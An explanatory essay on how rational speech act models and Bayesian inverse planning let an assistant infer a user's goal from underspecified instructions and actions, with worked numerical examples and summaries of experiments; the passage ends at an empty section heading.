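# Rational speech act and inverse planning models of how assistants should interpret instructions

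## What an instruction leaves unsaid

Interpreting an instruction means working out what a person wants done from what they say. The words alone are seldom enough, because people leave out whatever they expect the listener to know or guess. They are usually right to, since spelling everything out could take longer than doing the job themselves. Linguists study the gap between words and intended meaning in the field of pragmatics, and computer scientists have tried since the 1970s to write programs that can infer what a speaker means. Two families of mathematical models now describe how a listener might do this. Rational speech act models infer a speaker's meaning from their choice of words, while Bayesian inverse planning infers a person's goals from their actions. All assistants, from kitchen robots to language models with access to someone's files, need to make inferences of this kind.

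Suppose a user keeps three folders on a computer: old invoices, old photos and new invoices. The user tells an assistant, "Delete the old one," which could refer to either the old invoices or the old photos. This is an *underspecified instruction*, one whose words fit several different things the speaker might want done. The assistant cannot observe the user's *goal*, the outcome the user wants, so it has to infer it from the instruction, the contents of the disk and whatever it knows about the user. Asking would settle the matter but interrupt the user, while a wrong guess could delete a decade of photos.

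### How instructions fall short

The folders example involves ambiguous reference, where a phrase meant to pick out one thing fits two. *Plan recognition and cooperative response* (McEleney, 2006) gives a simpler case, "the ball" when there is a red ball and a blue one. Context can resolve the ambiguity. Someone who has just picked up the red ball can ask "Shall I pass the ball?" and expect the hearer to notice that only one ball is in a position to be passed.

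An instruction can be unambiguous and still lack detail. "Book a table for Friday" doesn't give the hour, the restaurant or the number of guests, so the assistant has to fill these in or ask. Other instructions give only part of a plan. If someone says "open the door" and the door is locked, the listener must first find the key. Instructions also leave out limits that users take for granted, and no one could list them all. A user who says "Free up some space on my laptop" would not expect to have to add "but keep the only copy of my thesis".

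A mistaken request differs from the others because its words may be perfectly clear. Suppose a driver asks for the nearest service station, and it is closed. Perrault, Allen and Cohen point out in *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence* (1978) that answering only "Two blocks east" would mislead the driver. To give the useful reply, "It's closed", the listener has to understand why the driver is asking. It remains an open question whether to follow the words or the goal behind them in such cases.

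These kinds overlap in practice. The user with three folders may have forgotten that the old photos are there. The ambiguity would then result from a mistaken belief, and an assistant that considered only the meaning of "old" would miss this.

### What a listener adds to the words

The standard account of how listeners fill such gaps comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Conversation is usually cooperative to some degree, and under Grice's *cooperative principle* each speaker should contribute what the exchange requires at that point, given its accepted purpose. The principle covers several more specific maxims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, the maxims of quantity are that speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. The course sheet *Grice's System* lists the rest, which are that speakers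 should say nothing they believe false or lack evidence for, be relevant, and be clear, brief and orderly.

The maxims matter more as premises for the listener's inferences than as rules of good conduct. In an example from Davies (2000), one person asks whether there is another pint of milk and the other answers, "I'm going to the supermarket in five minutes." Taken literally, the answer has nothing to do with milk. The listener assumes it is relevant anyway, works out what the speaker must believe for it to be relevant, and concludes that the milk has run out and that more is coming. Grice called this kind of implied meaning a *conversational implicature*.

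Grice's examples of implicature are mostly statements, but the idea extends easily to orders like "delete the old one," and some philosophers have extended it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicature*, Braun (2011) also uses the term for what people convey by asking questions and giving orders. The folder instruction carries at least two implicatures. One is that the other folders should stay, since a user who wanted more deleted would have said so. The other is that the user thinks the phrase is enough to identify the folder, which is a clue to what the user has in mind.

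A speaker can cancel an implicature but not the literal content of an instruction. If the user says "Delete the old one, and the others too if you need the space", the second half removes the suggestion that the other folders should stay, without contradicting the first half. "Delete the old one, but don't delete any folder" is a contradiction, because the words themselves ask for a folder to be deleted. Literal content belongs to the sentence, whereas an implicature is a conclusion the listener draws from the sentence together with an assumption about the speaker, so the speaker can disown that conclusion and leave the sentence intact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about statements, noting that a speaker can add "I do not mean to imply" that there is any doubt about something, and what he said before can still be true.

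Context can also cancel an implicature without the speaker explicitly denying it. If the user has just explained that the whole disk must be empty before the laptop goes back to the shop, "delete the old one" no longer suggests that the other folders will be kept, and sounds more like the first of several steps. An assistant must therefore treat implicatures as less certain than the literal meaning, and drop them when a later remark or a new fact counts against them.

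### Requests as steps in a plan

Grice described the conclusions listeners reach but gave no procedure that a machine could run. At the end of the 1970s, a group working mainly at the University of Toronto supplied one by borrowing from research on automated planning. A planning program represents each action by its preconditions, which must hold before the action can succeed, and its effects, which hold afterwards. It builds a plan by working backwards from a goal. It finds actions that would achieve the goal, then finds other actions that would satisfy the preconditions of the first ones.

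Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, proposed that saying something is one more action of this kind. In their first definition of a request, the speaker must believe that the hearer can perform the act and that the hearer believes this too. The effect is that the hearer comes to believe that the speaker wants the act done. They deliberately leave out whether the hearer then wants to do it, treating that as a further step called CAUSE-TO-WANT, which they admit to having trivialised. In their worked example, a program has the goal of getting John out of a room. John won't leave unless he wants to, so the program plans a request. If it already represented John as wanting to leave, it would plan nothing.

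A listener can run the same process in reverse, inferring the speaker's plan from the words. The Toronto group's favourite setting was the information desk of a railway station. When a passenger asks when the next train to Montreal leaves, the clerk in Perrault and colleagues answers, "At 6:15 at Gate 7," although the passenger didn't ask about the gate. A shorter exchange shows the steps. The passenger says only "The 3:15 train to Windsor?", which has no verb and doesn't state what the passenger wants to know. The clerk expects people at the desk to want either to board a departing train or to meet an arriving one. The station is in Toronto, so a train *to* Windsor must be departing, and the passenger must want to board it. The clerk then looks for obstacles, meaning parts of the plan that the passenger cannot easily manage alone. The passenger knows the time but probably not the gate, so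 the clerk says, "Gate 8."

*A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (Perrault and Allen, 1980) describes a working program that played the clerk, along with its rules. One rule is roughly that if a person wants to perform an action, they plausibly want its effects. Since many such rules can apply at once and none is certain, the program rated each candidate plan. When several incompatible readings branched from one point, the program divided the rating among them. It also lowered the rating of any plan whose effects were already true. This explains why "Can you pass the salt?" works as a request. The asker usually knows that the hearer can pass it, so a plan to find that out would be pointless, and the hearer looks for a better one.

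Sometimes two readings remain plausible. In an example from Perrault and colleagues, a passenger asks a clerk, "When is the Windsor train?" The passenger could be travelling to Windsor or meeting a friend from there. The clerk adopts the goal of finding out which, asks "The train to Windsor?", and gives the time once the passenger says yes.

Allen and Perrault's companion paper, *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts*, distinguishes two reasons a clerk might reply "Yes, at 3:15" when a passenger asks, "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" The passenger may have intended the clerk to work out that she wanted the time, in which case she requested it. Or she may have asked only a yes-or-no question, and the clerk added the time to be helpful. If he can't give the time, he owes her an explanation in the first case, but in the second he only needs to answer the yes-or-no question.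 The psychologist Herbert Clark made a related distinction about listeners in *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (1979), proposing that they are sometimes expected to answer both the literal and indirect meanings ("Yes, I do, it's six") and sometimes only the indirect one ("It's six"). The difference between what someone asked for and what the listener thought would help matters little when a clerk gives out train times, but it is serious when an assistant can delete folders.

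These papers were the first detailed computational treatment of requests, though Cohen and Perrault credit earlier work by Bruce and Schmidt as their inspiration. The papers also state their limits. Their model of a person contains beliefs and goals but no obligations or feelings, so it has no obvious place for what a user has or has not permitted. Their dialogues have one fixed topic and one shared task. The plausibility ratings come from rules of thumb, and the theory does not determine how much more likely one reading is than another.

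### Putting numbers on the guess

Probability theory offers a principled replacement for those ratings. Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, goes further and argues that Gricean pragmatics rests on assumptions about humans that fit language models poorly, and that probabilistic accounts, which treat communication as optimisation, fit them better. The two approaches differ less than this suggests, because the probabilistic models keep Grice's cooperative speaker and assign probabilities to the speaker's choices.

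Bayes' rule does the basic work. The listener starts with a *prior*, the probabilities of the possible goals before the evidence comes in, and ends with a *posterior*, their probabilities afterwards:

P(goal | evidence) = P(evidence | goal) × P(goal) / P(evidence)

The bottom line is the sum of the top line over all the possible goals, so that the posteriors add up to one.

The Windsor train example can be worked through with invented figures. Of every 100 people who ask the clerk about a Windsor train, 80 want to board one and 20 have come to meet one. Those who want to board say "the Windsor train" 30% of the time and "the train to Windsor" otherwise. Those meeting a train say "the Windsor train" 60% of the time and "the train from Windsor" otherwise. So "the Windsor train" would come from 24 people boarding (30% of 80) and 12 people meeting a train (60% of 20). When the clerk hears that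 phrase, the posterior probability that the person wants to board is 24 out of 36, or two thirds, down from a prior of 80%.

Actions are evidence of a person's goal, just as words are. Suppose the person is also carrying a suitcase, and that nine in ten people boarding a train carry one, compared with three in ten people meeting a train. If luggage and phrasing are unrelated among people with the same goal, the 24 for boarding falls to 21.6, the 12 for meeting a train falls to 3.6, and the probability of boarding rises to six in seven.

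All of this depends on knowing how often a person with a given goal would say or do each thing. An explicit probability model of that is a *speaker model*, and both families of theory usually build theirs on the softmax choice rule:

P(option) = exp(α × value of option) / sum of exp(α × value) over all options

The value of an option is how well it serves the person's goal, minus the effort it takes. Because the value is in an exponent, the probability of an option rises steeply with its value, but even a poor option has some chance of being chosen. Only differences in value between options affect these probabilities. The *rationality parameter*, α, measures how reliably the person picks the best option. By convention, it is written α for choosing words and β for choosing actions. If one of two options is better by one unit of value, the person picks it 50% of the time when α = 0, 73% when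 α = 1, and 95% when α = 3.

This parameter, α, represents how carefully the clerk assumes people choose their words, and changing it can change how he interprets the same phrase. If his figures describe speakers with α = 1, then at α = 2 the odds between any two phrases are squared. People boarding now say "the Windsor train" about 16% of the time, and people meeting a train say it about 69% of the time. The posterior for boarding drops to 47%, so the clerk's best guess is now that the person is meeting a train. At α = 0 the phrase carries no information, and the probability of boarding returns to its prior of 80%.

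An assistant can get from an instruction to a goal in three ways. The first is to model the user's choice of words, as rational speech act models do, and ask why a user with old photos to delete would say "old" when "photos" alone would have identified the folder. The second is to model the user's choice of actions, as inverse planning does, and ask which goal would explain what the user has been doing. The third, *learned instruction following*, is to learn the mapping from instructions to responses from data, as today's language models do when they are trained on human text, examples and feedback. Developers then don't need a separate speaker model or have to choose a prior or an alpha, but they can't simply look up either value in the finished system.

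## How the rational speech act model interprets words

A user who wanted the old photos deleted could have said "photos", which fits only one folder. No single word identifies the old invoices, so a user who wanted those deleted would have to choose between "old" and "invoices". An assistant that hears "old" should therefore lean towards the old invoices. The rational speech act (RSA) model, which the Stanford psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, calculates how strongly it should lean.

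In the model, a listener interprets words by reasoning about why a speaker would choose them. The speaker chooses words by predicting how a simpler listener would interpret them. This simpler listener takes words literally and doesn't reason about the speaker.

### The three formulas

The simpler listener is the *literal listener*, who rules out only the meanings that the words make false:

Literal(goal | words) ∝ fit(words, goal) × P(goal)

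Here "fit" is 1 if the words are true of the goal and 0 otherwise. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the listener divides by the total to make the probabilities add up to one. The model does not require such listeners to exist. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, describes the literal listener as a "dummy" component that ties the calculation to the ordinary meanings of words.

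The *pragmatic speaker* picks words by how well a literal listener would understand them, less the effort of saying them:

Speaker(words | goal) ∝ exp(α × (log Literal(goal | words) − cost(words)))

This is the softmax rule again, with the value of an option filled in. Words have a value of 0, the logarithm of 1, if they leave the literal listener certain of the right goal, and −0.69 if they leave the listener 50% certain of it. False words have a value of minus infinity, so the speaker never uses them. If the cost term is zero for all words, the formula reduces to the literal listener's probability raised to the power α.

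The *pragmatic listener* assumes that a pragmatic speaker chose the words, and applies Bayes' rule:

Listener(goal | words) ∝ Speaker(words | goal) × P(goal)

Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) show in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* that when the literal listener has equal priors, the speaker's formula splits into three factors that correspond to three of Grice's maxims. The factors are truth (quality), how few things the words fit (quantity), and brevity (manner). The parameter α affects only the last two, so a speaker with a low α may be vague or long-winded but never says anything false.

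### Working through the folders

Suppose the user can say only "old", "new", "invoices" or "photos". The three folders are equally likely targets, and all four words take equal effort to say.

The model starts with a literal listener. "Old" fits the old invoices and the old photos, so the listener gives each a probability of 1/2. "Invoices" fits the old and new invoices, which also get 1/2 each. "Photos" fits only the old photos and "new" fits only the new invoices, so in both cases the listener is certain.

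At α = 1, the speaker chooses words in proportion to those probabilities. For a user who wants to delete the old photos, "old" scores 1/2 and "photos" scores 1. Dividing each by their total, 3/2, gives probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. For a user who wants to delete the old invoices, "old" and "invoices" both score 1/2, so the user is equally likely to say either. The full set of speaker probabilities is:

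| Folder the user wants deleted | "old" | "new" | "invoices" | "photos" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old invoices | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Old photos | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| New invoices | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The pragmatic listener reads down the column for the word the user said. The entries under "old" are 1/2, 1/3 and 0, which add up to 5/6. The priors are equal, so they cancel out. The posterior for the old invoices is 1/2 divided by 5/6, or 0.60, and the posterior for the old photos is 0.40. Scontras and colleagues get the same figures for a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, with "blue" in place of "old".

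At α = 4, the speaker raises each score to the fourth power. For the user with old photos to delete, "old" scores 1/16 and "photos" scores 1, so the probability of saying "old" falls to 1/17. For the user with old invoices to delete, the two words still score equally, so that user says "old" half the time. The posterior for the old invoices is 1/2 divided by (1/2 + 1/17), or about 0.89. For any α it is (2^α + 1) / (2^α + 3), which is 1/2 when α is 0 and approaches 1 as α grows.

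Unequal priors can reverse the result. Suppose the user has been complaining about old photos all morning, so the assistant starts with 60% on the old photos and 20% on each of the other folders. For simplicity, the literal listener still has equal priors. At α = 1, the old invoices score 0.20 × 1/2 = 0.10 and the old photos score 0.60 × 1/3 = 0.20, so the photos are twice as likely. At α = 4, the photos score 0.60 × 1/17 = 0.035, and the old invoices are more likely again, at 74%. Two assistants with the same information about the user would delete different folders because their developers chose different values of α.

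The effort of saying a word also affects how the model interprets it. If "photos" took 0.69 more units of effort than "old", its advantage in clarity would disappear, and with equal priors the two old folders would be equally likely again. The calculation also assumes that the user knows what is on the disk. For a user who has forgotten the old photos, "old" uniquely identifies the old invoices. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (2016), model speakers who lack full knowledge as choosing the words with the best expected value given what they know.

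The same formulas cover implicatures that don't involve picking out objects. Degen's example is "Alex ate some of the cookies", said when there were four cookies and Alex could have eaten any number from none to four. "Some" is literally true of one, two, three or four, so the literal listener gives each of these 25%. A speaker who knew that Alex had eaten all four would say "all" four times as often as "some" at α = 1. The pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore cuts the probability of all four from 25% to about 6%. The model can make the conclusion "not all" more or less likely, whereas in the traditional account a listener either draws it or doesn't.

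### An experiment with bets

*Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012), a one-page paper, was the first test of the model. Participants saw three objects that differed in two respects, such as colour and shape, and bet on what a speaker meant or would say. According to the paper's supplementary materials, 745 people in the United States took part through the crowdworking site Mechanical Turk, and the analysis used one trial from each.

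The experiment used a different group of people to measure each part of Bayes' rule. One group of 206 people saw a marked object and bet on which word a speaker would use for it. A second group of 263 heard a word, such as "blue", and bet on which object the speaker meant. The remaining 276 learned only that the speaker had used a word they didn't know, and bet on which object the speaker meant. This last group's bets showed which objects stood out without an intelligible word, and Frank and Goodman used them as the prior.

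The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the speakers' average bets and at 0.99 with the listeners', where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The prior alone could not explain the listeners' bets, since it correlated with them at only 0.19. Frank and Goodman had fixed α at 1 and kept costs constant, so they could not tune either to improve the fit. Some of the agreement came from easy cases, though, in which the word fitted only one object and anyone would have bet everything on it. Without the predictions of 0 and 100, the correlation fell to 0.87, which is still high and is a better guide to how well the model handles ambiguity.

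Goodman and Frank report a close replication, and another study with more complex spatial language in which the model fitted somewhat less well. These experiments support the model as an account of how people, on average, interpret single words when they can see all the options. An assistant usually has to interpret longer instructions, with a much less clearly defined set of options.

### Speakers who aren't trying to inform

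A user who complains that a folder contains "a million duplicates" is exaggerating. The basic model can't account for this remark, because its speaker never says anything false. *Nonliteral Understanding of Number Words* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2014) extended the model to exaggeration by letting the speaker have different purposes, such as conveying a price or how she feels about it. Her words succeed if the literal listener ends up right about what she wants to convey, even if he is wrong about the rest. The pragmatic listener doesn't know her purpose, so he infers it together with the facts.

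In an invented example, 79 of 100 kettle buyers paid $50 and are content, 20 paid $50 and are annoyed, and one paid $10,000 and is annoyed. They can say only "It cost $50" or "It cost $10,000". Half of each group want to convey the price and half want to convey their feelings. The literal listener knows how common each case is, and α is 1.

An annoyed buyer who paid $50 says "$50" if she wants to convey the price. If she wants to convey her annoyance, "$50" would leave the literal listener only about 20% sure that she was annoyed, because most people who paid that much are content. "$10,000" would leave him certain, so she says it 83% of the time. About 8.3 of the 20 annoyed buyers who paid $50 therefore say "$10,000", compared with an average of 0.9 buyers who say it and really paid that much. On hearing "$10,000", the pragmatic listener is about 90% sure that the kettle cost $50 and that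 the buyer is annoyed.

People read such remarks in much the same way. Discover reports that the researchers asked 340 people about the prices of kettles, watches and laptops. Participants took a price of $10,000 for a kettle as an exaggeration and $50 literally, and they were more inclined to believe a precise figure such as $1,001 than a round one. Kao and colleagues found that their model predicted people's interpretations with high accuracy. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models' interpretations diverged strikingly from people's.

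Politeness works similarly, with kindness as the competing goal. In *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, Yoon and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose what a speaker would say about something a friend had made, such as a cake or a poem. According to the summary in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), speakers who wanted to be both kind and informative used indirect phrases, such as "not amazing" for a cake that deserved one star. In Yoon and colleagues' model, "not terrible" is especially informative about a poor rating (one heart on a scale from zero to three) because the listener infers that the speaker chose the phrase for social reasons. An assistant might therefore do well to offer a rewrite when a user calls its draft "not terrible".

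### From descriptions to requests

In all these examples, the speaker wants the listener to believe something. A user who says "Delete the old one" cares what the assistant believes only because that affects what the assistant does next. To cover requests, the model needs a speaker who values words by their effect on the listener's actions.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, compared three such measures of value. One speaker wants the listener to have accurate beliefs, as in the basic model. Another picks the best available action in advance and wants the listener to take it. Their "combined" speaker leaves the choice to the listener and values words by the average result:

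Value(words) = sum over actions of P(listener takes the action | words) × value of the action

Suppose that, for the user who wants to delete old photos, the right deletion is worth 1 and any wrong one is worth 0. A literal assistant that heard "old" would pick one of the two old folders at random, so saying "old" is worth 0.5 on average, while saying "photos" is worth 1. The gap widens if a wrong deletion does harm.

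Experiments like Frank and Goodman's cannot distinguish these speakers, because when one object is right and the others are equally wrong, the most informative words are also the most likely to produce the right choice. Sumers and colleagues therefore designed a game called *signalling bandits*, after the "multi-armed bandit", a standard problem about choosing between options with unknown payoffs. The listener chooses one of three objects drawn from a set of nine. Each object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. For instance, green is worth 2, blue is worth −2 and a circle is worth 1. The speaker knows these values and can send one message about one feature, which can be false, such as "circles are worth 2".

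In a simulation of all 84 possible sets of three objects, the speakers behaved very differently:

| What the speaker wants | True messages | Average reward in the set at hand | Average reward across all sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 100% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| The best single action | 33% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| The best average result | 36% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

The truthful speaker often told the listener about a feature that made no difference to the choice. The other two described only relevant features and exaggerated them, which more than doubled the reward but gave the listener false beliefs that did harm in other sets. The speakers became somewhat more truthful when they had to consider all nine objects at once. The combined speaker then sent true messages 53% of the time, and the average reward across all sets rose to 0.95. When this speaker always picked the best message, every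 message was true and the reward reached 1.28. A false message that helps in one situation tends to do harm in others, so a speaker who cares about many future choices has a reason to tell the truth.

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) followed up these simulations with real people, who played guides advising tourists on which mushrooms to pick. The guides could give an instruction to pick a particular mushroom, or a description such as "spotted mushrooms are worth 1". The researchers varied the number of patches each tourist would visit after hearing the advice, which they called the horizon, H. Their model speaker weighted the present patch by 1/H and unknown future patches by the remaining 1 − 1/H. An instruction is ideal for one visible patch but useless if the next patch doesn't contain that mushroom, while a description carries over to later patches.

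The 99 participants who passed the checks gave 2,772 pieces of advice. They preferred instructions when the tourist would visit one patch and descriptions when the tourist would visit more. Sumers and colleagues then measured how much different listeners could learn from this advice, using the average reward their choices would earn in future patches. A literal listener earned 0.79. A pragmatic listener who inferred both the horizon and the values from the advice earned 0.94, while listeners who assumed a fixed horizon earned 0.83 and 0.91. Most of the gain came from instructions, because a literal listener who hears "pick the spotted red one" learns nothing about any other mushroom.

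This suggests that an assistant can treat the form of a remark as evidence of how widely it applies. "Delete the old one" is mainly about the folders on the screen. "I never look at anything more than five years old" describes a general habit, so it also gives some evidence of what the user would want in other folders.

The participants departed from the model in one respect. A speaker who cared only about results would have said that spotted mushrooms were worth 2 when they were worth 1, because the exaggeration would have led tourists to better choices. People regularly chose the true description instead. In two later experiments, reported in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) found that people care about both truth and results, and trade one against the other by degrees when they conflict. This makes interpretation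 easier, because a listener can take a description more or less literally.

### Where the alternatives come from

The folder calculation compared "old" with only three other words because the example allowed no others. A real user could also have said "old invoices" or "old photos". If these phrases take no more effort than single words, then at α = 4 a user who wants to delete the old invoices says just "old" only one time in 18, and a user who wants to delete the old photos says it one time in 33. The posterior for the old invoices falls from 0.89 to 0.65, because a vague word is weaker evidence of what the user wants when a precise phrase would have been just as easy to say. If the second word adds one unit of effort, the posterior rises back to 0.88, but then someone has to decide how much effort a word takes.

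The model's interpretation therefore depends heavily on the set of *alternatives*, the other things the speaker could have said, which the theory doesn't supply. *Reasoning in Reference Games* (Franke and Degen, 2016) gives an everyday example. If Jones says "I hurt my finger", people assume that he doesn't mean his thumb, because "thumb" is short and would have come to mind. If Smith says "I hurt my toe", the same logic applies, but people are much less sure that he doesn't mean his big toe, because "big toe" comes to mind less readily.

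Experimenters usually avoid the problem by telling participants exactly which words the speaker could use. Goodman and Frank defend this as a way to show how the reasoning works, but acknowledge that real speakers have many more options. They also point to evidence that people consider the expense or effort of using each alternative. In one study, listeners drew different conclusions depending on how many dollars each message cost the speaker. In another, their conclusions depended on how hard each message was to type.

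Research on children gives another reason to separate pragmatic reasoning from the alternatives it compares. In one study, most five-year-olds accepted "some of the horses jumped over the fence" when all the horses had jumped, so they apparently didn't infer "not all" from "some". Yet three-year-olds showed signs of drawing similar inferences when the alternatives were simple objects in front of them. One explanation is that children can already reason pragmatically at three, and that the five-year-olds accepted the sentence because they didn't think to compare "some" with "all".

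This is a fair defence of the theory as psychology. It is less helpful to someone building an assistant, because a program needs an actual list of alternatives, and two reasonable lists gave 0.89 and 0.65 for the same word. Degen thinks the alternatives depend on context and lists scaling up the models among the main unsolved problems.

### Why people say more than they need to

People often include details that the listener doesn't need. Goodman and Frank discuss a game with three faces: one with a hat and glasses, one with only glasses and one with neither. "My friend has glasses" should be enough to pick out the face with only glasses, since a speaker who meant the face with both would have mentioned the hat. Helpful speakers often say "glasses and no hat" anyway. If a model penalizes every extra word, its speakers should rarely do this.

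An assistant that expects users never to include an unnecessary word could be misled. If a user says "Delete the old photos" when there is only one folder of photos, the word "old" is redundant, but the assistant might conclude that there are new photos somewhere and search for them.

Goodman and Frank reply that redundancy can be rational. A speaker who isn't sure that the listener will draw the implicature can add a few words to be safe. The model can account for this if words fit things by degrees, and Scontras and colleagues say the formulas can easily handle that change. Suppose each word scores 0.9 for a folder it fits and 0.1 for one it doesn't, to allow for mistakes. "Photos" then leaves the literal listener 82% sure of the old photos, and "old photos" raises this to 89%. A rational speaker will include the extra word if it takes little enough effort.

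They also reply that the model describes what listeners assume about speakers, which may be optimistic. They accept that real speakers work under time pressure and make mistakes, and they see fitting this into the model as an important challenge. The distinction is reasonable for a theory of human listeners, but an assistant has to interpret its actual speakers correctly, and sharing people's optimism doesn't help it do that.

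### How far people reason, and how much they differ

The basic model stops at a listener who thinks about a speaker who thinks about a literal listener. The mathematics also allows further rounds, in which a speaker anticipates this pragmatic listener and a new listener anticipates that speaker. In the folder example, one more round raises the posterior for the old invoices from 0.60 to 0.64 at α = 1, and from 0.89 to more than 0.999 at α = 4. The blog post *Exploring the Rational Speech Act framework* shows that in the equivalent game with coloured shapes, extra rounds add nothing if the speaker always picks the best word. Extra rounds therefore don't change which folder the assistant favours here, but they can turn a reasonable guess into near-certainty from one ambiguous word.

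Defenders of the model answer that people seldom reason more deeply than this. In several experiments that Goodman and Frank review, participants did no better than chance when a problem required deeper reasoning, although about 15% of people in a more complex study showed some sign of it. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* says in a note that one more level of reasoning is probably "reserved for very special relationships".

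Many people don't do all the reasoning that the basic model describes. Franke and Degen had participants interpret messages about monsters and robots, and analysed the answers of 51 of them. In the simple problems, the speaker's message was the only available one that was true of the intended figure, and participants chose correctly 77% of the time. In the complex problems, which have the same structure as the folder example, each of the two candidates also fitted another message, but only the wrong candidate's other message would have singled it out. Participants chose correctly 57% of the time in these problems, compared with 46% when the message gave them no basis for choosing.

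The model still fitted the averages almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.997. But an average of 57% could mean that everyone leans slightly towards the right answer, or that some people work it out while others guess. The individual results suggested that people differed in how they reasoned. Franke and Degen found that a model with listeners who reason to different depths predicted the interpretation data much better than one with only pragmatic listeners. Speakers varied less, and most behaved like the pragmatic speaker.

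Mayn (2026), in *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*, suggests that even 57% may be an overestimate. She asked participants to explain their answers and found that visual features of the monster and robot pictures let people choose correctly without pragmatic reasoning. When she used abstract shapes and colours, which were less prone to this problem, people who scored higher on logical reasoning and on *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about what others think, also did better at the game. Working memory made no difference.

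A defender of RSA can reply that none of this requires a different kind of theory. Franke and Degen built their mixture model from RSA's literal and pragmatic agents, and Mayn used RSA models to describe how listeners adjust to different speakers. Her participants read the same ambiguous message literally or as an implicature depending on how competent and cooperative they thought the speaker was, and they quickly revised that opinion during the exchange. An assistant could likewise estimate α separately for each user, though this would still assume that the user chooses words strategically.

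## How inverse planning infers a goal from actions

People also reveal what they want through their actions, often unintentionally. If a user spends ten minutes copying old photos to an external drive and then says "Delete the old one", they probably have the photos in mind, not invoices. *Inverse planning* infers a person's goal by finding the one that would make their observed actions a sensible plan. It assumes only that people tend to pursue their goals efficiently, so it can be used even when they don't choose their words strategically or don't speak at all.

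### The procedure

The assistant first lists the goals the person might have and gives each a prior. It then makes a plan for each goal, working out what reaching it would cost in total if the person took a given action next and continued as efficiently as possible. The softmax rule turns these costs into probabilities:

P(action | goal) = exp(−β × cost of reaching the goal via that action) / sum of the same over all available actions

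Bayes' rule then gives a posterior for each goal, which serves as the prior when the person acts again.

Suppose someone is standing in a corridor, with a coffee machine three steps to the left and a printer three steps to the right. Each step has a cost of 1. A person who wants coffee will take 3 steps in total if their first step is to the left, but 5 if it is to the right. These totals are reversed for a person who wants the printer. At β = 1, the person who wants coffee steps left 88% of the time, and the person who wants the printer does so 12% of the time. If the two goals are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person wants coffee is therefore 0.88 after one step to the left and 0.98 after a second.

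At β = 0.2, the same two steps raise the probability of coffee to only 0.60 and then 0.69. Each step to the left multiplies the odds of coffee by e^(2β), which is 7.4 at β = 1 but 1.5 at β = 0.2. At the lower value, the person would reach the machine before the assistant was 80% sure where they were going. The assistant's confidence therefore depends on both what it sees and how rational it assumes the person is. A stray step can convince it of the wrong goal if β is too high, and it may learn the goal too late to help if β is too low.

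### How well the method matches human judgement

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people infer goals in a similar way. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched dots representing aliens move through simple mazes with three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a solid wall in the middle, and others had a wall with a gap.

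A gap in a wall affected people's judgements of the alien's goal even when the alien didn't use it. If the alien walked around a solid wall, it could have been heading for either of two goals beyond. If the wall had a gap, participants thought the goal directly behind the gap was less likely, since an alien heading there would have taken the short cut. The rational speech act model uses the same reasoning, with words in place of routes. One advantage of mazes is that the map shows which alternatives were available.

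Baker and colleagues compared three inverse planning models and a simple rule based only on the latest move. The table gives the correlations with participants' judgements in this experiment and two later ones.

| What the model assumes | Current goal | Goal at an earlier point | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
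| A fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The goal is whatever the latest move was towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The corridor example shows why it matters whether a model allows the goal to change. If the person takes two steps left and then two steps right, the fixed-goal model returns to 50% for each goal, because the steps cancel out. A model with a 10% chance that the person changes their mind after each step puts the probability of the printer at 89% when β = 1. Most observers would probably also think that the person had changed their mind.

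The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, mainly because the latest move and the whole path usually suggested the same goal. But when an alien had walked around a wall instead of through its gap, and its latest moves fitted two goals equally well, participants rated one goal nearly twice as likely as the other, while the simple rule gave them about equal probability. A record of earlier actions is therefore most useful to an assistant when the current action is ambiguous.

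In the third experiment, 23 participants saw up to four complete paths and predicted which route the same alien would take from a new starting point. They expected it to make a detour if all its earlier paths had detoured through the same spot. Only the model that allowed for stops along the way could explain this. No single model was best at every task, so a developer has to decide in advance what kinds of goals people can have.

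The best value of β also varied. It was 2.0 for the most accurate model in the first experiment, 0.5 in the second and 5.0 in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that β may have been lower in the second experiment because the task was harder, or because participants expected erratic behaviour after reading that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go. The paths in the third experiment were less erratic. People seem to adjust their assumptions about rationality to the situation, which an assistant with a fixed β would not do. The researchers fitted β to the participants' answers, so the experiments give no general rule for choosing it.

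### Partial plans and planning mistakes

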